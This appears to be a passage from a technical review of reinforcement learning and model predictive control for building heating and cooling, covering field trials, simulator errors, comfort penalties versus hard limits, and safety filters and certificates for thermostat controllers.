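The case for RL was that it would replace the engineer who fits the equation by hand. The 2023 test took about 190 engineer-days, including around 150 spent on software that the team could reuse. Developing the RL agent with that software took about 45 more. Faults outside the controllers, mostly in the thermostat's online connection and the measuring equipment, interrupted the RL trial five times. Each fault took between half a day and two days to repair, and the trial lost about seven days of operation in total.

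Mulayim and colleagues estimate that each additional house would need about four days to install and connect sensors, with either controller. MPC would then need about five days of fitting and tuning, and RL about two. These figures are informed guesses. Pergantis and colleagues had earlier estimated that the work repeated for each house with MPC takes about 40 days, mostly for fitting, tuning and keeping the system running. The RL figure comes from a deployment on a simulated building. When the team reused its MPC software to cool the same house in summer, without the hand tuning, the work took two days, but the model wasn't accurate enough to achieve the same savings as in winter.

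The gap in discomfort is partly due to which days were counted. The figures include the RL agent's cold first days, which fell within its trial. They exclude any discomfort that residents suffered while engineers collected data and tuned MPC, because that work came before the MPC trial.

Neither controller comes close to paying for itself. The house's winter heating cost about $1,029 without MPC, so the savings in the table would be worth around $186 a year for MPC and $215 for RL. An engineer-day in the United States can cost more than $1,000. At $1,000 a day, the nine days of work for MPC would take nearly 50 years to recover, and the six days for RL would take nearly 30. Saving three days of engineering is an advantage for RL, but a manufacturer that built the sensors and the connection into the heat pump at the factory would remove the larger cost for both.

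## Field tests in Switzerland: training a controller before it acts on people

The controllers in Indiana and in Trane's plants did at least part of their learning while people were using the buildings. A controller can instead make its early mistakes in a simulator, or avoid many of them by first copying one that already works. Researchers have tried both at NEST, a research building with apartments and offices in Dübendorf, near Zurich. It belongs to Empa, the Swiss Federal Laboratories for Materials Science and Technology.

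### Thirty simulated summers

*Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that cooled one 23 m² office at NEST, where one or two people worked from Monday to Saturday. The researchers came mainly from ETH Zurich and the Polytechnic University of Turin, and Mitsubishi Electric's European research centre paid part of the cost. The office is cooled by water running through pipes in its concrete ceiling. Concrete responds slowly, so a controller that waits until the room is too warm acts too late. Every five minutes the agent, a neural network, chose how far to open the water valve. The room had to stay between 22 and 24 °C from 07:00 to 21:00.

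The simulator was a small set of equations like the one for the example office. The main one was

C · dT/dt = (T_out − T) / R_out + (T_n − T) / R_n + (T_s − T) / R_s + Q_sun

T_n is the temperature of the room next door, and R_n is the resistance of the wall between them. T_s is the temperature of the concrete ceiling, which a second equation tracks as the water cools it, and R_s is the resistance between ceiling and room. The team fitted the constants to two weeks of records from the summer of 2022. On another week of that summer, the predictions were off by 0.59 °C, more than a quarter of the 2 °C comfort band. The equations also missed sharp peaks in the late afternoon, probably from lights and appliances that no sensor measured.

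The team trained thirty versions of the agent, each on thirty simulated 91-day summers with the weather of 2022, and kept the one with the best balance of energy use and comfort. In the simulator, the chosen agent used 12 to 51% less energy than three sets of hand-written rules and spent less time outside the band. It used 29% more energy than an idealised MPC given the equations and a perfect weather forecast.

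### A baseline of six days

In the real office, the best of the three rule sets ran from 24 to 29 June 2023 and the agent from 1 to 19 July. The building's operators then lowered the water temperature, which raised the ceiling's cooling power, and the researchers trained a second agent for the new conditions.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2023 | 1–19 July | 23 July–21 August |
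| Cooling power available | about 600 W | about 750 W |
| Degrees outside the comfort band, compared with the rules | 69% lower | 68% lower |
| Average cooling, compared with the rules | 9% lower | higher |

Averaged over both phases, the agents used about as much energy as rule-based control. The most useful result of the trial is that an agent trained entirely in a rough simulator ran an occupied room for weeks without trouble. The 68% figure is less certain because it depends on six days in June.

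Silvestri and colleagues tried to correct for weather by multiplying each day's figures by two ratios: average outdoor temperature divided by that day's, and average sunshine divided by that day's. If the average day is 25 °C, the correction multiplies the discomfort on a 20 °C day with half the usual sun by 2.5. If the same temperatures were in Fahrenheit, the factor would be about 2.3. With so few baseline days, one cloudy day could change the result considerably.

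The rules were also a weak baseline. During working hours they opened the valve only after the room had passed 24 °C, and because the ceiling responds slowly, the room was bound to overshoot. In the simulator, a PI loop (PID without the derivative term) set to 23 °C came within about 5% of the agent on comfort, though it used more energy. The team had no time to test that loop in the real office, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement required learning.

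*Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this trial in a table of real-world tests, with energy savings of 15 to 50% and 25% better comfort, but those figures come from the simulator.

The agent ran on a remote computer, which had to flip a signal between true and false every thirty seconds to keep control. If the signal stopped changing, the building's default controller took over. Connections failed often, particularly in the second phase, so the researchers discarded the data from any day with at least two and a half hours of interruption.

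### Copying the rules first

A simulator has to be fitted to each building, so the same group tried doing without one. *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) describes a heating trial in the same office. From 15 to 30 November 2023, the rules controlled the ceiling while a computer recorded the conditions and the valve position every five minutes, producing about 4,300 pairs. The team trained a neural network on these pairs to reproduce the valve positions. The network then controlled the office's heating from 23 February to 7 March 2024 and kept learning from the results.

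Gnu-RL, the forerunner of the Indiana agent, had already started with imitation in a real building, although they believed that nobody had done so before them.

The researchers simulated the rules and a PI loop in a digital twin, a detailed model of the room, instead of running them in the office during those two weeks. The simulations used the same weather and occupancy. The researchers also replayed the agent's recorded valve positions in the twin, so that any errors in the model would affect all four controllers. The kilowatt-hours in the last three rows below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

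| Controller | Heat used in two weeks | Degrees outside the band (agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 37 kWh | 100 |
| Original rule, 21 to 23 °C | 63 kWh | 175 |
| Same rule, 21 to 22 °C | 60 kWh | 115 |
| PI loop aimed at 22 °C | 54 kWh | 42 |

The agent used 41% less energy than the rule it had copied and 38% less than the narrower version. The PI loop kept the room in the band much better. The loop's energy figure is doubtful, because Silvestri and colleagues say it used 45% more than the agent but also call it the least efficient of the four controllers. Both statements can be true only if the agent used 45% less than the loop, which would put the loop at 68 kWh. Narrowing the rule's band, without any learning, removed about a third of its discomfort.

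The researchers credit the agent's savings largely to learning in the office. This is hard to accept in full because the software updated the agent only every 576 steps, or two days at five minutes a step. That left time for about seven updates, and the algorithm limits how far each one can change the agent's choices. By the end the agent had learned to switch the heating off earlier than the rule did, but some of the 41% saving probably came from imperfect copying, from the random variations it tried around the copied settings, or from errors in the twin. The twin's temperatures differed from the real ones by 0.53 °C, and the agent tended to keep the room near the lower limit, where a half-degree error can change whether a reading counts as discomfort.

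Starting from a copy did not prevent every mistake. Between the sixth and seventh days, the agent left the heating off during working hours even though the room was below 21 °C. Silvestri and colleagues suspect that it was relying on the occupants' body heat to warm the room. The fallback did not take over because it responded only to malfunctions and lost connections, and the agent was working normally. They recommend adding thresholds that would also trigger the fallback in unsafe conditions, much as broken limits did in the Trane trial. They also noticed that the agent changed the valve position constantly, which could wear out the valve.

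The method still needs monitoring and control equipment. Adding it to a building that has none is estimated to cost €5,000 to €20,000 for each separately controlled zone and to take one to three months.

### More heat must never mean a colder room

Another group at Dübendorf kept the simulator but learned it from data. An ordinary neural network can make good forecasts and still be wrong about causes. In most records the heating runs when the weather is cold and the room is losing heat, so a network may conclude that heating goes with falling temperatures. An agent trained against that network could learn to warm a room by turning the heating off. For a room at 20 °C, a usable simulator has to respect a constraint like this:

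- Heating off for the next hour: 20.0 °C
- Heating on for the next hour: 20.4 °C, or any other figure above 20.0 °C

*Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021) builds the constraint into the structure of the model. The forecast is the sum of two parts, T = D + P. D is a neural network that learns how the temperature would move without heating or heat losses. P is a running total that changes at each step:

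P_next = P + a·u − b·(T − T_out) − c·(T − T_n)

Here u is the heating power, T_out the outdoor temperature and T_n the temperature next door. Because a, b and c are always positive and u is not an input to D, more heating can only raise the forecast, whatever patterns appear in the records.

The test case was a bedroom in UMAR, a NEST apartment with two bedrooms on either side of a living room and more than three years of records. *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control* (2022) describes training agents in a physically consistent simulator, because they could learn spurious behaviour without that constraint. In 2025, researchers tested a two-part controller in real rooms. An agent trained in a physically consistent simulator managed the temperature, and a small room-specific module turned its decisions into heating commands. Adapting the controller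 to a new room meant changing only the module, which required a few weeks of data. Energy savings averaged 13% across simulations and real tests. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026), Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues trained their agent in the same type of model of UMAR, but worked only in simulation.

The constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its size. The researchers had no meters for the heat delivered to each room in UMAR, so they estimated it from the apartment's total, the pipes' design flow rates and the time each valve was open. If a bedroom's pipes carry less water than they were designed to, the model understates how much a given amount of heat warms the room. The constraint also doesn't apply to the sun's effect, which is modelled in the unconstrained part, D, so it would not have prevented the Indiana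 agent's error of treating sunshine as cooling a house.

### How wrong a simulator can be

For *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory built four models of one test house with different insulation and air leakage, so their rates of heat loss differed by roughly 30%. The researchers trained agents on each model and then let them control the heating in the real house. Every agent kept the temperature within 1 °C of the setpoint, although the agents had learned different strategies and the house stored more heat than any model assumed.

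Feedback probably explains much of this. An agent that reads the real temperature at every step can heat for longer if the room is colder than its simulator predicted. It is less able to correct errors when it must act hours ahead. In the example office, which starts at 15.6 °C with 1 °C outside, heating at full power from 05:30 brings the room to 21 °C by 08:00. If the real room loses heat 30% faster than the simulator assumed, it reaches only 20.3 °C by then, and if it stores 30% more heat, it reaches 19.8 °C. The agent cannot make up the difference by 08:00 because the heater is already at full power. The laboratory also expects simulator accuracy to matter more for demand response, which depends on how long a room stays warm without heating.

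A trial in Madrid showed a different kind of error. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained an agent on simulated winters with random changes in weather and in the temperatures occupants requested. With no further training, the agent then controlled the heating in an occupied three-storey house from 24 March to 5 April 2026, setting the heat pump's water temperature and the floor valves every half hour. One zone briefly rose above its comfort range, by less than 1 °C. Several rooms were at or near their upper limits even with their valves shut, because the simulator had modelled the sun's heat inaccurately.

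Too much sun in a Madrid spring is a mild problem, and heating control can do little about it. In the simulator, the agent let one bedroom fall as much as 2 °C below its lower temperature limit in the coldest months, and a trial in late March could not test this weakness. Some of the researchers work for Georg Fischer, which is developing the controller as a commercial product.

Google has released an open simulator, the Smart Buildings Control Suite, that lets researchers compare agents on the same building. In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on 14 days of July weather. The score combines energy and comfort, and closer to zero is better. On those same days, the agents scored −119 and −115, while the building's ordinary schedule scored −168. Both agents also beat the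 schedule on two-week periods starting in August, September, October and November.

The July agents thus coped with new weather, but the simulated building stayed the same, so the test does not address errors in the simulator. The ordinary schedule was also a weak baseline. Goldfeder and colleagues recorded one agent's actions and replaced them with averages over longer and longer periods. Even a single fixed setting for each week beat the ordinary schedule, although the researchers tested the averages on the same fortnights they came from, so the fixed settings reflected some information about the weather that would not have been available in advance. An agent that beats a poor schedule may therefore have found little that a careful engineer would miss.

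Test rooms offer an intermediate step between a simulator and people. Guo, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control*, used a real 60 m² office at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. They put six heated mannequins at the desks and released carbon dioxide to imitate breathing. Over nine days the agent kept the room comfortable in some conditions and failed in others, without exposing anyone to the failures. Because mannequins can't open a door or complain, such a room tests the equipment and the physics better than it tests how people respond.

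### One room in a larger building

A trial in one room limits the number of people exposed, but it can distort the measured energy savings. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) calculate the size of this error in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*. Suppose a room's outer wall lets through 45 W for each degree of temperature difference and its inner walls let through 90 W. If a controller keeps the room one degree cooler, the room's heating falls by 135 W. But the neighbouring rooms now lose 90 W through the inner walls, and their heating has to replace it. The building therefore saves 45 W, a third of what a meter in the room shows.

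When the price of heat changes slowly, the overestimate as a share of the true saving is simply

(heat flow per degree to the neighbours) / (heat flow per degree to the outdoors)

In this example it is 90/45, or 200%. Khabbazi and Kircher also simulated a five-day cold spell in a building with these walls, where an optimiser controlled a quarter of the floor area. Heating that quarter cost $1.83 less, an apparent saving of 18%, but heating the rest cost $1.21 more. The true saving was $0.62, or 1.5% of the building's bill. According to the formula, none of the apparent saving is real for a room with no outer wall.

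Of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, 46 covered trials that controlled only part of the building, and none of those papers explicitly accounted for heat from neighbouring rooms. The result is calculated and has not yet been tested in the field. It also assumes that the neighbouring rooms stay at a steady temperature, which an empty room with its heating off would not.

The Indiana and Madrid trials controlled whole houses, so this bias does not arise there, but the NEST office is exposed to it. On 16 August 2023, the office's temperature dropped sharply when someone opened the door to a neighbouring room, which was at about 22 °C. The agent closed the valve, and the neighbouring room's cooling cooled the office instead.

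The bias probably matters little to the summer trial's main result, which was about comfort. On the hot August days that Silvestri and colleagues show in detail, the agent held the office close to 24 °C, while the rules, once triggered, cooled it towards 22 °C. If the office was also warmer on average under the agent, some of its heat leaked next door, and the building may have used slightly more energy than the even result suggests.

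The winter figure of 41% is more likely to overstate the saving. The agent kept the office cooler than the rules did, so more heat must have come in from warmer rooms nearby, and the comparison counted only the heat from the office's own ceiling. The correction depends on the walls, and in the summer simulator's equation it equals R_out/R_n. The researchers had already fitted both constants, so they could estimate the correction for this office without another experiment. The same caution applies to any saving measured in a single UMAR bedroom, because the bedroom shares a wall with the living room.

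## Comfort as a price or as a limit: simulated experiments and safety filters

The Indiana trial used both a penalty for each degree-hour away from the residents' schedule and a 17 °C floor that Mulayim and colleagues applied to both controllers. Researchers cannot repeat the same winter in a real house, so they compare the two approaches in simulators.

### The two formulations

Let E_k be the energy a controller uses in time step k, and c_k the discomfort in that step, in Kelvin-hours outside the comfort band. The soft formulation is

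minimise Σ (E_k + w · c_k)

and the hard formulation is

minimise Σ E_k, with c_k = 0 at every step

The penalty weight w sets how many kWh of energy use the controller treats as equal to one Kelvin-hour of discomfort. Suppose a room is at 18.5 °C for 15 minutes when its lower bound is 20 °C. The shortfall is 1.5 °C for a quarter of an hour, so c_k is 0.375 Kelvin-hours. At a weight of 2 kWh per Kelvin-hour, the penalty is 0.75 kWh. Warming the example office by 1.5 °C takes at least 3 kWh, so for a single quarter-hour the controller would leave the room cold. If people will be there for ten hours, the same shortfall adds up to 15 Kelvin-hours and a penalty of 30 kWh. Heating takes much less energy than that, so the controller would heat the room.

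This measure treats one hour at two degrees below the band as equal to two hours at one degree below. Some controllers penalize the square of the deviation, which makes the colder hour twice as bad as the two milder ones together. A squared penalty is also almost zero for the first tenth of a degree, so the controller will nearly always let the room slip slightly outside the band if that saves energy. With a linear penalty, a high enough weight removes every violation that the controller can foresee and avoid, and the soft and hard formulations then give the same plan. Neither penalty depends on how many people are in the room.

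### A price that adjusts itself

A planning controller can treat the hard limit as a condition that every plan must meet, but the designers of an RL agent have to turn the limit into a reward. Constrained RL does this by setting a budget d for total discomfort and letting the training procedure search for the price that meets it. The price is a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, and after each round of training the software updates it:

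λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J − d))

J is the average discomfort the current controller causes, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the budget is 1 Kelvin-hour a day, the price starts at 2 kWh per Kelvin-hour, and η is 0.5. If the agent causes 3 Kelvin-hours a day, the price rises to 3 kWh. The agent then heats more and discomfort falls to 2, which is still over budget, so the price rises again to 3.5. If discomfort then falls to 1, the price stays at 3.5, and if it falls to 0.4, the price drops to 3.2. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint.

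The penalty weight changes in response to past discomfort, so it can lag behind the agent's behavior. The agent exceeds the discomfort limit while the weight is still low, then becomes overcautious once the weight is too high. The update adds up past errors, like the integral term of a PID controller, and some researchers damp the swings by adding the proportional and derivative terms. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that this adds settings to tune and often does no better than the plain update.

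Even a price that settles perfectly only keeps average discomfort within the budget. Over a 90-day winter, a budget of 1 Kelvin-hour a day allows 90 in total. An agent could meet it by holding the band exactly on 80 days and leaving the house 1.5 degrees too cold for six hours on each of the ten coldest, when cold is most dangerous. J is also an average over the weather and conditions in training, so keeping it within the budget doesn't guarantee the same result in a winter unlike those.

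Zhang and colleagues explain that a single price tends to produce this pattern because it makes the agent too cautious where the limit is easy to keep and too lax where it is hard. They instead use a neural network to set a separate price for each situation, and add a squared penalty that takes effect immediately while the learned price is still adjusting. They prove that the prices converge under standard assumptions. In a building, such a network could set a higher price on a one-degree violation at six on a freezing morning than on a mild afternoon.

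### The same house under both formulations

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, November 2026) tested the two formulations with both MPC and RL on one standard simulated house. The house is a 192 m² home in Brussels, where a 15 kW heat pump warms the floors and a family of five is out from 07:00 to 20:00 on weekdays. The comfort band was centred on 22.5 °C, and its width varied between tests but was always greater when the house was empty. Every 15 minutes, the controller set the speed of the heat pump's compressor.

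The soft controllers were an MPC and two RL algorithms, SAC and DDPG, each tested at twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. The hard MPC used a weight of 1,000, high enough for a linear penalty to act like a limit. The hard RL agents used a Lagrange multiplier, capped at 100, with a budget of zero. Each RL agent trained on about 34 simulated years, and the researchers repeated the training five times from different random starts.

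The table gives averages over three two-week test periods outside summer. The kilowatt-hours are calculated from the paper's figures per square metre.

| Controller | Comfort formulation | Electricity in two weeks | Kelvin-hours outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control loop | none | 480 kWh | 59.1 |
| MPC | soft, weight 2 | 415 kWh | 6.5 |
| RL (SAC) | soft, weight 2 | 405 kWh | 13.1 |
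| RL (DDPG) | soft, weight 2 | 409 kWh | 14.3 |
| MPC | hard | 442 kWh | 4.3 |
| RL (SAC) | hard | 540 kWh | 7.5 |
| RL (DDPG) | hard | 530 kWh | 12.7 |

At the largest weight, the three soft controllers differed by at most 2% in energy use. Changing from soft to hard comfort limits raised energy use by 7% for MPC, 30% for DDPG and 33% for SAC. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm.

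The table supports that conclusion for the soft controllers' energy use, but less well for the other results. At weight 2, MPC caused half as much discomfort as either RL agent. Among the hard controllers, SAC used 22% more electricity than MPC and was less comfortable. Both hard RL agents used more energy and caused more discomfort than the soft MPC, so the label "hard" is a poor guide to how well a learned controller keeps a room within its band.

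The 30% and 33% figures also depend on the cap of 100 on the multiplier. The simulated house has no cooling, and a test can start with the temperature already outside the band, so no controller could bring discomfort to zero. With a discomfort budget of zero, the multiplier could therefore only rise, and it reached the cap in every run. The hard RL agents were in effect soft agents with a very large weight. For comparison, ordinary weighted agents trained at a weight of 100 used 595 kWh (SAC) and 543 kWh (DDPG).

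The weights are easier to judge in units of electricity. In this house, a weight of w makes one Kelvin-hour equivalent to 4w kWh. The twelve weights run from 0.08 to 8 kWh, and the cap of 100 equals 400 kWh, about as much as the house uses in two weeks. The $3 per degree-hour in Indiana was worth 20 kWh at that trial's electricity price.

At the lowest comfort weights, the best-scoring policy was to leave the heating off, which produced 2,390 Kelvin-hours of discomfort in two weeks, or an average of about seven degrees outside the band. MPC began to heat only at a weight between 0.07 and 0.11. It planned 24 hours ahead and gave no value to warmth left in the floor after that, which made heating look less worthwhile. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with a hotel cooling controller in *From Data to Valves*. A bonus for using less energy than a target rewarded the controller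 for closing the cooling valve while comfort collapsed, so they removed the bonus.

Most of the change in energy use came between weights of 0.05 and 0.4, or 0.2 to 1.6 kWh per Kelvin-hour. Above that range, avoiding each further Kelvin-hour took steadily more energy. Going from the largest soft weight to the hard formulation used about 13 extra kWh for each Kelvin-hour avoided with MPC, 25 with SAC and 75 with DDPG. DDPG used 121 kWh more but avoided only 1.6 Kelvin-hours, much less than the variation between its five training runs.

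The experiment covers one building in one climate, with perfect weather forecasts and an MPC model fitted to the same simulator it controlled. MPC also had better information than the RL agents, including forecasts of the heat from people and appliances. MPC did better in the two cold test periods, and SAC did better in the mildest one. Both methods compare more favourably with the ordinary control loop. Half of that loop's discomfort fell in the two hours after the comfort band narrowed, because it had no advance information about the change. The hard MPC used 8% less electricity than the loop and caused less than a tenth of its discomfort.

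### Who chooses the weight

At 30 cents per kWh, the sensitive range of weights amounts to roughly 6 to 50 cents for an hour spent one degree too cold. The person who picks a weight in that range, usually an engineer, decides how cold the family will be and how much it will pay. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies of RL for heating and cooling, which found 68 reward structures whose weights researchers had chosen by trial and error. With this method, an engineer who won't live in the home judges whether the temperature graph looks reasonable.

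Choosing the comfort weight is even harder when one person pays for the heating and another lives with the temperature. A landlord who pays would prefer a low weight, and the tenant a high one. Engineers can't settle that disagreement by tuning, but they can run the simulation at several weights and show the people affected the results, for example 409 kWh and 14 Kelvin-hours of discomfort against 415 kWh and 6.5 Kelvin-hours. Most people could choose between those two, even if they struggled to put a price on a degree of discomfort, as the building managers in the Trane trial did.

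*User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (Shi and Jones, 2026) lets the user set a budget for average discomfort instead of a weight. When the house stays within its comfort band, the unused budget accumulates and the controller gradually widens the band to save energy. When the house exceeds the budget, the controller narrows the band again. In the paper's settings, each unused Kelvin-hour widens the band by one degree, up to a cap.

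The test used the same simulated Brussels house, during the coldest part of the year. Discomfort was very close to the budget with four different kinds of building model, while tuning a weight gave results that varied more from run to run. A budget of about half a kelvin-hour a day cut energy use by 31.9% compared with the house's standard controller, and a budget ten times as large cut it by 35.7%, so much of the saving did not come from accepting more cold. The standard controller kept the empty house at 20.5 °C, though the band allowed 16 °C, so a simple timer would probably have achieved part of the saving.

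Shi and Jones then ran the controller in an occupied Swiss house for three six-day periods in spring 2026. They set the lower limit at 21.5 °C and reduced it in sunny weather, following the residents' feedback.

| Setting | Allowed, Kelvin-hours a day | Measured, Kelvin-hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Heat pump's own control | – | 0.2 |
| Budget, March | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Budget, May | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Budget, April | 4.8 | 2.7 |
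| Weight of 50 | – | 0.5 |
| Weight of 5 | – | 1.5 |
| Weight of 1 | – | 5.2 |

The April test used little more than half its budget because the weather was too mild to cool the house further. The tests with weights lasted only two days each, and every test had different weather, so the trial gives no reliable estimate of energy savings. It does show that the residents could agree to a figure beforehand and get roughly that, whereas they could not have known what to expect from a weight of 5 or 1.

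The budget limits only the average violation, so 1.4 Kelvin-hours a day over six days would permit one night at three degrees below the limit for nearly three hours. The controller guards against this by never loosening the band by more than half a degree itself, but an open window or a model error can still cause a large drop below the limit that is not apparent from the average.

### A filter on each command

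A **safety filter** checks each command just before it reaches the equipment. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on the physical world, divides the filter into a monitor that evaluates commands and a mechanism that replaces unsafe ones.

Suppose a room must stay above 20 °C. In each time step it loses 0.5 degrees, and the heater adds 1.0 degree at full power. If u is the heater's power as a fraction of the maximum, the next temperature is

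T_next = T − 0.5 + 1.0 · u

With the room at 20.2 °C, keeping T_next at 20 or above requires u ≥ 0.3. If the learned controller outputs 0.1, the filter sends 0.3 instead, while an output of 0.6 passes unchanged. If the equation is right, the room stays at or above 20 °C however badly the controller is trained.

If the equation could be wrong by 0.2 degrees, the filter has to allow for the worst case by requiring 20.2 − 0.5 − 0.2 + u ≥ 20, which gives u ≥ 0.5. The extra heat makes up for not knowing exactly how the room will behave. An error of 0.64 degrees, the Indiana agent's typical error when predicting an hour ahead, would raise the minimum to 0.94, and the filter would run the heater at almost full power near the limit. Google and Trane's controller set its margin according to how much the predictions of its ten networks differed.

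A **control barrier function** makes the same idea more gradual. It defines a quantity h that is positive while the room is safe, here h = T − 20, and limits how quickly h may shrink:

h_next ≥ (1 − κ) · h

where κ lies between 0 and 1. With κ = 1, this is the simple filter above. With κ = 0.5, the room may use up only half of its remaining margin in each step. At 20.6 °C it must therefore stay at 20.3 or above, which requires u ≥ 0.2, although the simple filter would still allow the heater to be off. The filter begins to intervene earlier and more gently, and usually picks the permitted command closest to the one that the agent proposed.

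According to *Physical AI*, the guarantee holds only if the system starts in a safe state, the model is valid, a permitted command exists and the timing is consistent. The filter also needs fresh readings with justified error bounds. For example, a thermostat above a radiator might show 20.2 °C when the air around the sofa is at 19.7 °C. The filter would send the command 0.3, as designed, and the temperature around the sofa would fall to 19.5 °C.

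Many fixed safety layers in buildings limit the controller's commands without forecasting the temperature. The 17 °C floor in Indiana blocked low setpoints, but it could not have kept the house at 17 °C if the heat pump had broken down. Ali and colleagues' hotel controller can change a cooling valve by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes, whatever its networks propose. This limit is fixed, so training can't weaken it. It slows mistakes but doesn't prevent them, since the controller could still close a fully open valve in 50 minutes and let a guest's room heat up. So far the system has calculated valve positions for 104 units but has not applied them.

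### When no safe action exists

Now suppose a cold front makes the same room lose 1.4 degrees per step. At 20.2 °C, the room would need u ≥ 1.2, but the heater's maximum is 1.0. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, point out that setting a limit does not ensure that any command can satisfy it. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) addresses the same problem in vehicles, where a driver who brakes too late can't avoid the wall even at full braking.

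A filter that looks only one step ahead can let a room reach that point. In the table, the cold front lasts five steps, the room starts at 22 °C, and the learned controller proposes no heat.

| Step | Filter looks one step ahead | Full power from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 °C | 22.0 °C |
| 1 | 20.6 °C | 21.6 °C |
| 2 | 20.0 °C | 21.2 °C |
| 3 | 19.6 °C | 20.8 °C |
| 4 | 19.2 °C | 20.4 °C |
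| 5 | 18.8 °C | 20.0 °C |

The one-step filter allows the first proposal because 20.6 °C is within the limit. It raises the heat to 0.8 in the next step, but after that even full power isn't enough to stay within the limit.

A backup-based filter avoids this by simulating one step of each proposed command followed by the backup controller, here full power. It accepts the command only if the room stays within the limit throughout. In the example, one step without heat followed by four at full power would leave the room at 19.0 °C, so the filter rejects the proposal and heats at once.

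The result then depends on the backup. In most buildings the natural choice is the old schedule, which may be worse than the learned controller. On the example office's cold night, the schedule reaches only 17.8 °C by 08:00. Suppose the limit is 20 °C at 08:00 and the learned controller plans to start at 05:30. At 05:30, a filter checks whether the schedule could take over a few minutes later and still reach 20 °C in time. It couldn't, so the filter rejects a plan that would have worked. Kim and colleagues identify a general weakness here, which is that the filter tests the safety of the backup instead of the controller in charge. A variant called gatekeeper tests several handover times and uses the latest one that works, so it would let the learned controller run until the office is warm.

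No filter can satisfy limits that contradict each other. The building must start the cold front at 22 °C to finish it at 20 °C, so with an upper limit of 21.5 °C the controller must break one limit or the other. The designer can leave the problem without a solution or allow violations and penalize them. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes this choice in general terms. If the designer adds slack, an allowance for violation, the software always finds a command, but the command may be unsafe. Removing the slack restores the safety guarantee, but in some states no command satisfies the limits.

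How strict a limit is in a building should depend on what it protects. Comfort limits can have slack, and in a cold front the best response is full power and a message to whoever runs the building. A compressor's minimum off time should have no slack, so if the room is at 20.0 °C and the compressor must stay off for five more minutes, the room has to get colder. Returning control to the old rules, as Google and Trane's controller did, helps only if those rules can handle the situation. In the cold front, an old schedule that had the heating off would make things worse.

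### A certificate after training

The alternative to running a filter at every step is to prove in advance that the trained controller never needs one. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, tried this in a simulation of eight zones, based on experimental houses in Ben Guerir, Morocco. The RL controller chose heating and cooling setpoints every ten minutes, and the comfort band was 20 to 26 °C.

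Their method uses Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast an output can change when its input changes. If a controller's constant is 8.3, changing its inputs by one unit can change its setpoints by at most 8.3 units. The researchers calculated the constant for the neural network and estimated similar constants for the building from simulated records. If a new situation lies close to a recorded one, the constants limit how far the next temperature can differ from the recorded next temperature. That limit, the buffer r, has four parts:

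r = 0.372 (room temperatures) + 0.277 (weather and other readings) + 0.332 (the controller's response) + 0.016 (disturbances) = 0.997 °C

The comfort band extends 3 °C either side of its middle. Ziadi and colleagues subtract the buffer from that 3 °C and report a certified safety margin of 2.003 °C.

The guarantee meant to protect occupants depends on several assumptions, and the paper does not establish all of them. The theorem's second condition requires every recorded temperature to lie at least r (about 1 °C) inside the band, between about 21 and 25 °C. Ziadi and colleagues show only that the temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C. If a room was recorded at 20.1 °C, a slightly different situation could take it to 19.1 °C under their own bound. The margin of 2.003 °C does not account for this, because it compares the buffer with the width of the band and ignores how close the rooms came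 to its edges.

The theorem also requires every possible situation to lie close to a recorded one. The researchers measured this by taking the largest distance between any record and its nearest neighbour, which was about 0.01 °C for the room temperatures. This measure can miss gaps between groups of records. For example, records at 21.00, 21.01, 24.00 and 24.01 °C all have a neighbour within 0.01 °C, but a room at 22.5 °C is about 1.5 °C from the nearest. Such a gap would matter a great deal, because one of the estimated constants implies that a one-degree difference between two starting temperatures could grow to 35 degrees in ten minutes. No house behaves like that, and the buffer is small only because the method assumes the records leave almost no gaps.

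The certified controller also differs from the one that produced the paper's main results. The first version used 2.4% less energy than a rule-based controller and had at least one zone outside the band 15.4% of the time. Another agent used 27.6% less energy but was outside the band 37.8% of the time. For the certificate, the researchers retrained the first version with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort. They explain that more weight on energy pushes the rooms towards the edges of the band and makes the controller harder to certify. The proof doesn't cover real houses, weather outside the records or families who don't follow the simulated timetable.

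### A guarantee for the grid

The word "safe" in a paper's title may refer to meeting a grid operator's request rather than to the people in the room. Jüni and colleagues, whose simulated apartment at NEST appeared in the previous section, built a filter that guarantees the building meets such a request, for example to use 30% less energy than usual between 18:00 and 04:00, a form of demand response. They added the filter because RL alone did not always comply, even with a penalty in its reward.

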